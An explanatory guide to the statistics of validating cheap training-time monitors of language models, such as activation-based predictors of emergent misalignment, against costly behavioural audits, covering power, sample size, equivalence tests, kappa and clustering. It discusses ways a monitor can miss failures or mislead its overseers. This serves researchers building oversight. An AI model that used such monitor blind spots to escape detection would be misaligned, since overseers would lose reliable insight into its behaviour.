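# Statistical Power for Validating Cheap Training-Time Monitors Against Behavioural Audits

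## What it means to validate a monitor against an audit

A training-time monitor is a measurement taken during a language model's training and used to predict how the model would behave under testing. A behavioural audit tests that behaviour directly by running the model on prompts or tasks and grading what it does, which takes more time and resources. To validate the monitor, a team runs both on the same cases and checks whether the monitor's results match the audit's closely enough for a given purpose. Most of the statistical methods come from medicine, where doctors have long had to decide whether a quick test can replace a slow one.

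Suppose a team fine-tunes a model, meaning it trains an existing model further on a small, specialised dataset. The team worries that the new data will cause bad behaviour far outside the dataset's subject, so it saves a copy of the model (a checkpoint) every ten training steps and wants to check each one for such behaviour. It could grade each checkpoint's answers to a set of questions, but it would rather use a small formula to predict the failure rate from the model's activations, the internal numbers that the network computes while processing a prompt.

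Auditing a checkpoint takes much more computation than monitoring it. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) audits each checkpoint with 72 generated answers, each graded twice by a model. Generating an answer requires new computation for every token (roughly, a word fragment). The monitor makes only one pass over each of 115 fixed prompts, followed by a little arithmetic, and needs no grader. For a run with 13 checkpoints, the audit requires 936 answers and 1,872 grading calls. Fitting the monitor's formula also requires auditing many checkpoints beforehand, but the team does this once and can reuse the formula in later runs.

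Monitors and audits also measure different things. An audit measures behaviour on a particular set of prompts. A monitor measures an internal signal that accompanied bad behaviour in the runs used to fit it, and that link may not hold for a new dataset or model. The calculations below use the audit's verdict as the truth (the reference label), although audits also make mistakes.

### The two-by-two table

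Suppose the team runs the monitor and the audit on 1,000 checkpoints, each from a separate training run so that the cases are independent. The numbers are invented.

| | Audit: failure | Audit: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Monitor does not flag | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, the share of cases that are failures, is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity, the share of failures that the monitor flags, is 45 of 50, or 90%, so the miss rate is 10%. Specificity, the share of safe cases that the monitor does not flag, is 855 of 950, or 90%, so the false-alarm rate is 10%. The monitor and audit agree on 45 + 855 = 900 of the 1,000 cases, so overall agreement is also 90%.

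Overall agreement is close to useless here. A monitor that never flagged anything would agree with the audit on all 950 safe cases, so it would score 95% and beat the real monitor while catching no failures. This is one reason to report sensitivity and specificity separately. Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019) give another in *Targeted test evaluation*, a guide to designing studies of medical tests: a missed case and a false alarm usually have different consequences, and a single score does not show which occurred.

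Prevalence changes the mix of errors even when the monitor stays the same. Korevaar and colleagues give the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, used on 100 patients. If 50 are ill, the expected errors are 5 misses and 5 false alarms. If 10 are ill, they are 1 miss and 9 false alarms. In the team's table, with prevalence at 5%, only 45 of the 140 flags (32%) mark a real failure. This may surprise readers who took "10% false-alarm rate" to mean that 10% of alarms are false.

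All of these figures are estimates, and a different batch of 1,000 checkpoints would have given somewhat different ones. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formula for model evaluation scores, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a proportion p measured on n cases, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

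For specificity, n is 950, and the interval runs from 88% to 92%. Missed failures are the more worrying error, but only 50 of the 1,000 cases help estimate sensitivity, because safe cases don't show how many failures the monitor catches. With an n of 50, the interval runs from 82% to 98%. The recipe is rough with so few cases, and an exact binomial method gives about 78% to 97%.

### Why "no significant difference" is not agreement

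A hypothesis test assesses whether the data give grounds to reject a null hypothesis, which is usually the claim that two things do not differ. The significance level is the risk the researcher accepts of rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, usually 5%. Power is the probability that the study detects an effect of a stated size when that effect exists. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that a study of a given size would detect with, say, 80% power.

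*A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), Anthropic's summary of Miller's paper, says that with few questions "small differences will likely go undetected". Miller's worked examples compare two models on the same questions. Under assumptions he calls fictional but reasonable, detecting a 3-point difference in score with 80% power takes about 969 questions. In another example, with 198 questions and one noisy answer per question from each model, the minimum detectable effect is about 13 points, so the study would usually miss a real gap of 5 points.

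A team needs a monitor with 90% sensitivity and has ten audited failures to test it on. The monitor catches seven. Under the null hypothesis that its true sensitivity is 90%, it would catch seven or fewer about 7% of the time. That is above the 5% significance threshold, so the team reports no significant shortfall from the target.

This is true but not very informative, because the exact 95% interval for seven out of ten is 35% to 93%. If the monitor's real sensitivity were 70%, a study of this size would have detected the shortfall only about 35% of the time. With five failures instead of ten, it would have been even less likely to do so. Counting non-significance as success therefore favours small studies, even though they provide weaker evidence.

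Comparing failure rates can also mislead, however much data a team collects, because a monitor can match the audit's rate while flagging different cases. Suppose the audit finds 10 failures in 100 cases and the monitor flags 10 of the other 90. Both put the failure rate at 10%, so a test of the difference between the rates will not reject the null hypothesis, even though the monitor's sensitivity is zero. A team therefore has to decide whether it needs the monitor to match the audit's failure rate or to identify the same failures.

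Reversing the burden of proof fixes the first problem. Korevaar and colleagues use the null hypothesis that sensitivity, specificity, or both are below their minimums. The team may reject it only if the lower ends of both confidence intervals are above their minimums. A small study produces wide intervals and so fails, as it should. With minimums of 85%, the invented monitor passes on specificity (lower end 88%) but fails on sensitivity (lower end 82%), even though both estimates are 90%.

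Validation requires minimums for both sensitivity and specificity, because a team can raise sensitivity as high as it likes by lowering the score at which the monitor flags, until it flags everything. If the claim is about a difference, such as the gap between the failure rates measured by the monitor and the audit, an equivalence margin serves the same purpose as the minimums. The margin is the largest difference that would still count as agreement, and the team sets it before seeing the data. The whole confidence interval for the difference must then fall within the margin.

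### Replacing, triggering or shrinking the audit

A team that finds that its monitor agrees with the audit might make one of three different decisions. It might stop auditing and rely on the monitor, use the monitor to decide when to run the audit, or keep auditing but on fewer items. Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues (2006), in *Comparative accuracy*, drew a similar distinction for new medical tests, which can replace an existing test, come before it as triage, or supplement it as an add-on. Relying on the monitor alone corresponds to replacement, and using it to trigger audits corresponds to triage. Auditing fewer items has no close counterpart in their scheme.

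Replacing the audit with a monitor requires the strongest evidence. Korevaar and colleagues say that a replacement test should usually be at least as good as the old one on both sensitivity and specificity. A monitor scored against the audit can't appear more accurate than the audit, because every disagreement counts as the monitor's error, so a team can show at most that the loss in accuracy is acceptably small. Once the audits stop, nobody finds out about new misses. Since a test's accuracy varies with the setting, the validation cases have to resemble the runs on which the team will later use the monitor alone.

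Triggering is a more modest claim, and Nghiem and colleagues make it for their monitor. An audit follows every flag and rules out the false alarms, so a false alarm leads only to one unnecessary audit. A missed failure goes undetected because no audit follows. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* (2026), a medical paper on the reporting of accuracy studies, recommends that researchers state both a test's role and the rule for combining results. Triggering is an "and" rule, under which a checkpoint counts as a failure only if the monitor flags it and the audit confirms it.

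How much specificity a trigger needs depends on which resource is scarce. Korevaar and colleagues describe a useful triage test with 99.9% sensitivity and only 30% specificity. On the team's 1,000 checkpoints, such a test would miss almost no failures and still avoid auditing 285 of the 950 safe ones. A 2013 analysis of tuberculosis testing, *Optimal Triage Test Characteristics to Improve the Cost-Effectiveness of the Xpert MTB/RIF*, likewise concluded that triage with high sensitivity and modest specificity could make an expensive confirmatory test much more affordable.

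Things look different when the audit budget has a hard ceiling. Bouttell and Hawkins (2021), in *Evaluation of Triage Tests When Existing Test Capacity Is Constrained*, modelled rapid COVID-19 tests ahead of a laboratory test with limited capacity. Triage led to the identification of more cases, and more again when the triage test had high specificity. The invented numbers make it easy to see why. Say the team can afford 100 audits:

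| How the team picks its 100 audits | Cases flagged | Failures found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with no monitor | – | 5 |
| From flags, sensitivity 99.9%, specificity 30% | 715 | 7 |
| From flags, sensitivity 90%, specificity 90% | 140 | 32 |

The monitor with near-perfect sensitivity barely improves on picking at random, because its false alarms use up the budget.

Using the monitor to shrink the audit calls for different evidence again. Here the monitor scores every case, the audit covers a random sample, and the team uses the sample to measure and correct the monitor's errors. The invented monitor flags 140 of 1,000 cases, which would put the failure rate at 14%, nearly three times the true 5%. That error would disqualify it as a replacement for the audit, but it may be tolerable here because the team can estimate the overcount from the audited sample and subtract it. The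 team has to show that the combined estimate is more precise than one from the audited sample alone, but the monitor doesn't have to meet a fixed minimum sensitivity. The result is a corrected failure rate, which doesn't identify which of the unaudited checkpoints failed.

None of the three decisions covers using the monitor to judge whether a change to training made the model safer. That is a surrogate validation problem, and it requires evidence from many such changes.

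### Costs come before sample size

Whether a monitor is good enough depends on how much harm its misses and false alarms do. Compare the invented monitor with one that has 98% sensitivity and 60% specificity. On the same 1,000 checkpoints, the first makes 5 misses and 95 false alarms, and the second makes 1 miss and 380 false alarms. The second avoids 4 misses but adds 285 false alarms, so it is the better choice only if one miss is worse than about 71 false alarms. When the monitor is used as a trigger, a false alarm leads to one unnecessary audit. A miss might waste a training run, or it might lead to the release of a model that gives people dangerous advice. The team has to state how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss, because no statistical method supplies that ratio.

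Korevaar and colleagues suggest setting minimum sensitivity and specificity by asking how many misses and how many false alarms would be acceptable in 100 cases. Their example is a set of rules for spotting streptococcal throat infection in children, which Cohen and colleagues had tested. About 35 in 100 children with a sore throat have the infection, and experts wanted 80–90% sensitivity. At 85%, doctors would treat about 30 of the 35. The researchers wanted no more than 40 children in 100 to receive antibiotics, which left room for 10 of the 65 uninfected ones, so specificity had to be at least about 85%. Both minimums were based on the consequences of errors and set before anyone looked at how the rules performed.

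The sample size depends on the gap between the minimum and expected performance. With a minimum of 85%, Korevaar and colleagues calculate that a study needs 179 infected children if the expected sensitivity is 92%, and 76 uninfected children if the expected specificity is 95%, for 90% power at a one-sided 5% significance level. At 35% prevalence, finding 179 infected children means recruiting about 511. Cohen and colleagues had made no such calculation. One of their rules had estimates above both minimums, but the confidence intervals extended below them, so they could not tell whether the rule was inadequate or the study too small. Such omissions are common. In a survey of 126 published accuracy studies that Korevaar and colleagues cite, no more than 11% justified their sample size.

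Failures make up 5% of cases for the team with the checkpoints, so getting 179 failures takes about 3,580 audits. If the team decides that misses are serious enough to raise the minimum from 85% to 90%, while still expecting 92%, it needs roughly 1,770 failures, or about 35,000 audits.

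## How many items are needed to show agreement

Once a team has set its minimums or its margin, it can work out how many items the study needs. The calculations below assume that the items are independent and that the audit is always right. When either assumption fails, the study usually has to be larger.

All of the calculations compare the gap that the study has to detect with the noise in the measurements. For model evaluations, a common starting point is Miller, who adapted his formula from a guide to economic experiments. He also cites a 2020 paper on power by Card and colleagues, so the idea did not start with him. His formula gives the minimum detectable effect, δ, for two models, A and B, that answer the same questions:

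δ = (zα + zβ) × √((ω² + σA²/KA + σB²/KB) / n)

Here n is the number of questions. zα depends on the significance level and is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test, while zβ depends on the power and is 0.842 for 80%. The term ω² is the variance across questions of the gap between the two models' average scores. The terms σA² and σB² measure how much each model's answers vary when it gets the same question more than once, and KA and KB are the numbers of answers the team collects from each model per question.

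Solving for n gives the sample size:

n = (zα + zβ)² × (ω² + σA²/KA + σB²/KB) / δ²

Since the formula divides by δ squared, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions.

Collecting more answers per question reduces only the σ terms. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from about 13 points to 7.5. Even with unlimited answers, it would be about 6.6 points, because ω² remains. A monitor that reads activations on fixed prompts returns the same score every time, so its σ² is zero and only repeating the audit helps. With Miller's other numbers unchanged, collecting ten audit answers per question instead of one would lower the smallest detectable gap between monitor and audit from 10.5 points to 7.1.

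Miller's formula is for finding a difference. A team that wants to show agreement has to adapt the formula to the kind of agreement they need.

### Sensitivity above a minimum

Suppose the team wants to show that its monitor catches more than 90% of failures, and it believes that the true figure is 97%. The number of audited failures it needs is

n = (zα√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + zβ√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

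where p₀ is the minimum and p₁ is the sensitivity that the team expects. Only a result above the minimum counts as success, so the test is one-sided and zα is 1.645. With 80% power,

n = (1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.171)² / 0.07² ≈ 83.

This is the same formula that produced the 179 infected children in the throat-infection example.

Dividing the 83 failures by prevalence gives the number of items to audit, which is 1,660 at a prevalence of 5% and 8,300 at 1%. The answer also depends heavily on how good the monitor really is:

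| True sensitivity (minimum 90%) | Failures needed | Items at 5% prevalence | Items at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 1,303 | 26,060 | 130,300 |
| 95% | 184 | 3,680 | 18,400 |
| 97% | 83 | 1,660 | 8,300 |
| 99% | 42 | 840 | 4,200 |

If a team plans for a sensitivity of 97% but its monitor's true sensitivity is 95%, the team will test fewer than half the items it needs. Planning for a sensitivity near the low end of estimates from earlier data is safer.

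Dividing the required number of failures by their prevalence also gives a sample size that is sufficient only on average. The team would expect to find 83 failures among 1,660 items, but about half of such studies would find fewer. Auditing about 1,900 items would give the team roughly a 90% chance of finding at least 83.

The calculation for specificity is the same, except that n counts safe cases and the team divides it by one minus the prevalence. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* describes the conventional procedure in medicine of calculating both totals and using the larger. When failures are uncommon, sensitivity gives the larger total. Showing that specificity is above 85% when the truth is 90% takes 283 safe cases, or 298 items at 5% prevalence. The 1,660 items needed for sensitivity would include more than five times the 283 safe cases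 needed for specificity.

The formula approximates the number of catches with a normal distribution, which is a rough fit when the monitor is likely to miss only two or three failures. The binomial distribution gives the exact answer. With 83 failures, a monitor whose true sensitivity is only 90% would miss three or fewer 2.8% of the time, and four or fewer 7.3% of the time. To keep the risk of wrongly passing such a monitor below 5%, the team can allow at most three misses. A monitor with 97% sensitivity would stay within that limit 76% of the time, slightly below the planned 80%.

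| Audited failures | Misses allowed | Power if true sensitivity is 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 76 | 3 | 81% |
| 83 | 3 | 76% |
| 89 | 4 | 87% |

A sample of 76 failures gives more power than a sample of 83. Both allow three misses, and the seven extra failures only give the monitor more chances to exceed that limit. At 89 failures the limit rises to four, and from there on the power never drops below 80%. With numbers this small, it's worth running the exact calculation before choosing a sample size.

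Many medical studies choose a sample size that will give a narrow confidence interval and do not calculate power. *What is the significance of a new breast mass in women*, for example, used an expected sensitivity of 95% and a margin of 5 points either way. This required 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.05² ≈ 73 women with cancer, or 365 women in total at a prevalence of 20%. This method is sensible for estimating sensitivity, but 73 cases are too few to show that sensitivity exceeds 90%. If the monitor catches exactly 95% of them, the lower end of the interval will be almost 90%, so the study has only about an even chance of success.

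Narrower intervals require much larger samples. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria* gives sample sizes for tests of an inherited enzyme deficiency. For an expected sensitivity of 90%, an interval 10 points wide requires 158 people with the deficiency, and one 6 points wide requires 417. If 10% of the population has the deficiency, finding that many people means testing 1,580 or 4,170.

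### When the monitor misses nothing

If a study finds no misses, the usual standard error is zero and the usual confidence interval runs from 100% to 100%, which is too narrow to be credible after 20 or 50 cases.

The exact lower bound is easy to derive. If the monitor's true sensitivity is s, the chance that it catches n failures in a row is sⁿ. The 95% lower bound is the value of s at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

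sⁿ = 0.05, so s = 0.05^(1/n)

If the audit finds 59 failures and the monitor misses none, the lower bound on sensitivity is 95.05%, so the team can claim a sensitivity above 95%. To claim more than 99%, it needs 299 failures and no misses. At a prevalence of 5%, the team needs to audit about 1,180 items for the first claim and 5,980 for the second.

The same expression gives a shortcut called the rule of three. Write u for the miss rate, so that s = 1 − u. Taking logarithms of (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − u) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When u is small, ln(1 − u) is nearly −u, and so

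u ≈ 3/n.

The rule is cautious because it always overestimates the highest plausible miss rate. After 59 failures with no misses, it gives 5.1%, compared with an exact figure of 4.95%. After ten failures with no misses, it gives 30%, compared with an exact 26%.

These bounds are one-sided. A team that reports the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval has to replace 0.05 with 0.025 and needs 72 failures to get that lower end above 95%.

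Testing 59 failures is enough only if the monitor catches all of them, which is unlikely unless its sensitivity is very high. A monitor with 97% sensitivity would catch all 59 only 17% of the time, and one with 99% sensitivity would do so 55% of the time. For an 80% chance of catching all 59, the true sensitivity has to be about 99.6%.

To claim a sensitivity above 95%, the team needs 93 failures if the monitor misses one, and 124 if it misses two. The team has to choose among these plans before it starts. If it plans for 59 failures, sees one miss and then extends the test to 93, a monitor with a true sensitivity of exactly 95% would pass about 7.5% of the time, because it has had two chances to pass.

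### Equal failure rates

Sometimes the team only needs totals from the monitor, such as the failure rate of each checkpoint, and doesn't need to know which prompts caused the failures. The validation then has to test whether the monitor and the audit produce the same rate.

Items on which the monitor and the audit agree add equally to both failure counts, so any difference between the two failure rates comes from the discordant items, where the verdicts differ. Let b be the share of items that the monitor flags and the audit passes, and c the share that the audit fails and the monitor doesn't flag. The monitor's failure rate minus the audit's is d = b − c, and the discordant share is q = b + c.

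McNemar's test checks whether the discordant items split evenly. If there are 11, with 9 false flags and 2 misses, the calculation is the same as for 11 tosses of a fair coin. A split at least that uneven happens 6.5% of the time. To detect a true difference d, the team needs

n = (zα√q + zβ√(q − d²))² / d²

items. With 10% of items discordant and a true difference of 5 points, a two-sided 5% test with 80% power takes 312.

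That is the sample size for catching a monitor that is wrong by 5 points. To claim agreement, the team needs an equivalence test. It runs two one-sided tests, one against the claim that the monitor's rate is too high by the margin or more, and one against the claim that it is too low by that much. Both have to succeed. If each uses a 5% significance level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. When the true difference is zero, the sample size is

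n = (zα + zβ)² × q / m²

where m is the margin. The study can now fail in either direction, so the 20% risk of failure splits into 10% on each side, and zβ rises from 0.842 to 1.282. With 10% discordant items and a margin of 5 points,

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.10 / 0.05² ≈ 343.

A stricter team that wants the 95% interval inside the margin needs 421.

The team has to guess q before the study, and n grows in proportion to it. If 20% of items turn out to be discordant, the study needs 686 items. The calculation also assumes that the true difference is zero, which is optimistic. If the monitor's rate is 2 points too high, which is well within the margin, a study with 343 items would show equivalence only about 54% of the time. Restoring 80% power would take about 685 items.

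As in the earlier example of two matching failure rates, passing the test says nothing about individual items. The sample size above allows for 5% of items that are missed failures and 5% that are false flags. Those shares are compatible with very different monitors, depending on how common failures are:

| Failure rate, by both monitor and audit | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
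| 20% | 75% | 94% |
| 10% | 50% | 94% |
| 5% | 0% | 95% |

All four monitors have the same 80% chance of passing with 343 items, including the one that catches no failures.

The margin also has to be small compared with the failure rate. When 1% of items are failures, a monitor that never flags anything is off by only 1 point and would easily pass with a 5-point margin. A half-point margin would exclude it, but the study would then need about 3,426 items if 1% of items were discordant.

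### Correlation across runs

Some monitors predict a failure rate for a whole run. The team can then calculate the correlation, r, between the predicted and audited rates across runs. An r of 1 means that the pairs of rates lie exactly on a rising straight line when plotted, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship.

Estimates of r pile up as they get close to 1, so an interval of the form "estimate plus or minus" doesn't work well. Fisher's transformation stretches out the scale:

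z(r) = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On this scale the standard error is close to 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of independent runs. To show that the correlation exceeds r₀ when it is really r₁, the team needs

n = ((zα + zβ) / (z(r₁) − z(r₀)))² + 3.

If the minimum acceptable correlation is 0.8 and the true correlation is 0.9, the Fisher-transformed values are 1.099 and 1.472, and a one-sided 5% test needs 48 runs for 80% power. If the true correlation is 0.85, the test needs 253 runs.

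Showing that the correlation is above zero is much easier. When the true correlation is 0.9, about six runs are enough. A paper can therefore report a highly significant correlation from a handful of runs without estimating its size precisely. With ten runs and an observed correlation of 0.9, the 95% interval is 0.62 to 0.98.

The 48 items have to be separate training runs. Thirteen checkpoints from one run don't count as thirteen items, because each is a slightly changed copy of the one before.

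A monitor can also correlate highly with the audit and still agree with it poorly. If the audited failure rates of three runs are 10%, 20% and 40%, and the monitor predicts 5%, 10% and 20%, the correlation is exactly 1 even though every prediction is half the audited rate. This may not matter to a team that only wants to rank runs, but a team that stops training when the predicted rate reaches 20% would stop when the audited rate was 40%.

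The correlation also depends on how much the runs' true failure rates vary. For example, a monitor whose score is the true failure rate plus some random error might have a correlation of 0.9 across a very mixed set of runs. If the failure rates of the team's later runs vary only half as much and the error stays the same size, the correlation drops to about 0.72, even though the monitor is just as accurate. A study that mixes harmless datasets with ones designed to corrupt the model will therefore tend to report a higher correlation than the team will see on its ordinary runs.

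### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement between two graders, and it corrects for agreement by chance. It is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of items on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own rate of flagging but assigned its flags at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

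At a prevalence of 1%, a monitor that never fires agrees with the audit on the 99% of items that are safe, so pₒ = 0.99. Random assignment would produce the same agreement, because there are no flags to assign, so pₑ is also 0.99 and kappa is zero. For the invented monitor in the previous section, with 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity and 5% prevalence, pₒ is 0.90 and pₑ is 0.824, which gives a kappa of 0.43.

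Kappa also separates the four monitors that the equivalence test could not separate. Their kappas are 0.80, 0.69, 0.44 and −0.05, ordered from the highest failure rate to the lowest.

When the monitor and the audit have the same failure rate, π, the variance of an estimated kappa from a large sample is V(κ)/n, where

V(κ) = (1 − κ) × [(1 − κ)(1 − 2κ) + κ(2 − κ) / (2π(1 − π))].

To show that kappa exceeds κ₀ when it is really κ₁, the team needs

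n = (zα√V(κ₀) + zβ√V(κ₁))² / (κ₁ − κ₀)²

items. Suppose the minimum is 0.6 and the truth is 0.8, with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power. If half of all items are failures, V is 0.64 at the minimum and 0.36 at the true value, and the study needs 83 items. At a failure rate of 5% it needs 456, and at 1% it needs 2,203. The formula is less reliable at the low rates, since 456 items would contain only about 23 failures.

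The meaning of a given kappa also changes with prevalence. On a widely used scale, "substantial agreement" starts at 0.61. If 5% of items are failures and the monitor flags 5%, a kappa of 0.6, just below that threshold, corresponds to a sensitivity of 62%. Few teams would replace an audit with a monitor that misses 38% of failures, but a reader could take "substantial agreement" to mean that the monitor is good enough for that. It is better to set minimums for sensitivity and specificity and report kappa as a supplement.

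A measure with high agreement can still show a false difference between two conditions. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies in which a language model grades outputs in place of people. The conditions did not really differ, so a test at the 5% level should have found a difference 5% of the time. With a kappa of 0.81 between the model and the human graders, tests on the model's raw grades could find one about 37% of the time. For several other agreement statistics for graded scales, the risk of a false difference was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90.

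High agreement can still hide a difference between two versions when the few disagreements lean in one direction. In an example with synthetic data, Arawjo compared two versions of a feedback tool on 60 transcripts. The new version was better by 1.5 points out of 25, but it also wrote shorter answers, and the grading model favoured long ones. The grades showed no difference between the versions, even though the model's agreement with a human grader was 0.83. A monitor could mislead a team in the same way if a new training method changed the activations the monitor reads but not the model's behaviour.

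### What simulations show about small samples

Most of the formulas above depend on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent measurements approximately follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how many measurements are enough. They drew 100 true accuracy levels at random between 0 and 1. For each level, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes, from 3 questions to 100, and counted how often the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy. It did 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data thousands of times, also contained the true accuracy less than 95% of the time.

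The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all accuracy levels. The usual interval performs worst near 100%, which is where the sensitivity of a validated monitor should be. For a monitor with 97% sensitivity and 59 audited failures, the interval contains the true value only about 83% of the time. Nearly all of this shortfall comes from the 17% of studies that find no misses and so produce an interval of zero width.

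Better methods are easy to use. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for an observed proportion p is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. This pulls the estimate a little towards 50% and never gives a zero width. For the invented monitor that caught 45 of 50 failures, the Wilson interval is 79% to 96%, where the usual formula gave 82% to 98%. The team's monitor failed its 85% minimum either way, but a minimum of 80% would have changed the verdict.

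The phrase "Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints" in the paper's title is deliberately vague. According to the paper, there is no fixed number above which the usual interval becomes safe, and there is little reason to look for an exact threshold because the alternatives take almost no extra effort and do no worse on large samples.

Arawjo ran a wider set of simulations for samples of 15 to 100 and built the results into a free Python package, evalstats, which chooses a method to suit the data. For a single proportion, it uses the Wilson interval. For a test of paired pass-or-fail results, it uses the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which is less cautious because it counts only half the probability of the observed result. In the example with 9 false flags and 2 misses, this lowers the p-value from 6.5% to 3.9%.

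To estimate the size of a paired difference, Arawjo recommends a method by Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary item to each kind of disagreement, and two to the total, before applying the usual formula. If 343 items produce 17 false flags and 17 misses, the 90% interval extends about 2.9 points either side of zero, which is inside the 5-point margin. In the simulations, this method had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives than the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. No bootstrap method reached its stated coverage on paired pass-or-fail data, even with 100 items. The package reports no statistics below 15 items.

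Arawjo also shows that a small sample can mislead a developer who is choosing among several options. He wrote eight prompts for sorting support tickets, scored them all on 120 tickets, and then repeatedly drew 20 tickets at random. The prompt that scored highest on those 20 was the wrong choice 43% of the time. With intervals that allowed for the 28 possible comparisons, 20 tickets were almost never enough to rule out even the worst prompt, while 80 tickets ruled it out 97% of the time. Teams face the same problem when they try a monitor on many layers of a network and keep the layer that scores best. That layer's score will be partly luck, so the validation needs fresh items.

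The most encouraging sample size comes from *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which recommends at least 100 items. Its test assesses whether a language model can replace a human annotator when several people have labelled each item. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, swaps one for the model's label, and measures how well the three agree before and after. The model passes if the data show that the swap increases disagreement by less than 10%. In simulations with known correct labels, models that were more accurate than the human annotators passed 88% of the time with 100 items, 94% with 150 and 98% with 200. Less accurate models passed less than 5% of the time.

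The researchers then applied the test to 18 models and 20 real datasets. Among models that passed with 300 items, the typical number needed to pass was 111. That figure excludes every model that failed with 300, so it measures how many items a good annotator typically needs to pass, not how many would settle a doubtful case. Most of the simulations used four possible labels, and Omar and colleagues say tasks with only two labels need more items.

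A team validating a monitor shouldn't adopt 100 items as its target, because an audit usually has two verdicts and one of them may be uncommon. If 5% of items are failures, a sample of 100 contains about five. Even if the monitor catches all five, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is 0.05^(1/5), or about 55%. A sample of 100 may be enough to show that a monitor is about as consistent as another grader, but it can't show that the monitor rarely misses a failure.

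Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) planned a sample size for a related problem in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, which tests whether models that grade the safety of AI agents change their verdicts when someone rewords the safety policy without changing its meaning. They calculated that 300 items would give more than 85% power to detect a 5-point increase in changed verdicts over the grader's ordinary inconsistency, and that 200 items would give 80% power to detect a 7-point increase. Only about 10% of cases in their main dataset were ambiguous, so they chose ambiguous cases for half of their sample to have enough of them. One grader returned unreadable output so often that only 245 of the 300 items were usable. A team that needs 343 usable items should allow for similar losses.

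When a study has several criteria, calculating power by simulation is often simpler than looking for the right formula. *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) introduces sk-power, an open-source Python library that simulates evaluations and estimates their minimum detectable effects. The method is also simple enough to use without the library. A team assumes a prevalence, a sensitivity and a specificity, simulates a few thousand studies, applies its planned pass rule to each and counts how many pass. With exactly 83 failures, a minimum sensitivity of 90% and a true sensitivity of 97%, about 76% of the simulated studies would pass, and the team would know this before running 1,660 audits.

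## What counts as one observation, and what if the audit is wrong

The formulas so far treat every item as an independent observation, but data from training studies are nested. A model gives one or more responses to each prompt, an audit tests each checkpoint on many prompts, a run produces a series of checkpoints, and the runs share a few base models and datasets. Observations from the same group, such as neighbouring checkpoints in a run, tend to resemble each other.

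How much evidence a study contains therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim | What the study needs many of |
|---|---|
| This checkpoint has a certain failure rate on these exact prompts | Responses per prompt |
| This checkpoint has a certain failure rate on prompts of this kind | Prompts |
| The monitor will catch failures in later runs on the same model and dataset | Runs |
| The monitor will catch failures on new datasets or new models | Datasets or models |

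More data at a lower level, such as prompts, can't make up for too few samples at a higher level, such as training runs. Ten thousand prompts put to one run measure that run very precisely but don't show how different the next run will be. Across the 150 small models studied in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), the choice of pretraining data accounted for about 49% of the variance in how often safeguards failed, the pretraining run for 32%, and the random seed of the later safety training for only 19%. A team that varies only its fine-tuning seed could miss most of the variation it will meet later.

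### The design effect

When observations come in groups of m, the variance of an average is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, which measures how alike two observations from the same group are. At 0 they are no more alike than observations from different groups, and at 1 they are identical. The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect.

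The 217 dangerous checkpoints in Nghiem and colleagues' test of their monitor came from 24 runs, about nine per run. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 8.04 × 0.5 = 5.0, so the checkpoints carry about as much information as 43 independent ones.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 217 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 120 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 43 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 24 |

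The effective sample size is at least 24, the number of runs. Even 24 is too high for a claim about new datasets, because each run used one of the same two datasets.

The value of 0.5 for ρ is an assumption. For sensitivity, the relevant ρ is the correlation among the monitor's catches and misses within a run, which can be low even when failure rates within a run are nearly identical. It is close to zero if the misses are scattered one to a run, and high if one unusual run accounts for most of them.

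Values of ρ around 0.5 do occur in model evaluations. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large. Squaring that gives a design effect of 9.3, which implies a ρ of about 0.54. On RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, allowing for grouping made the standard error 10% larger.

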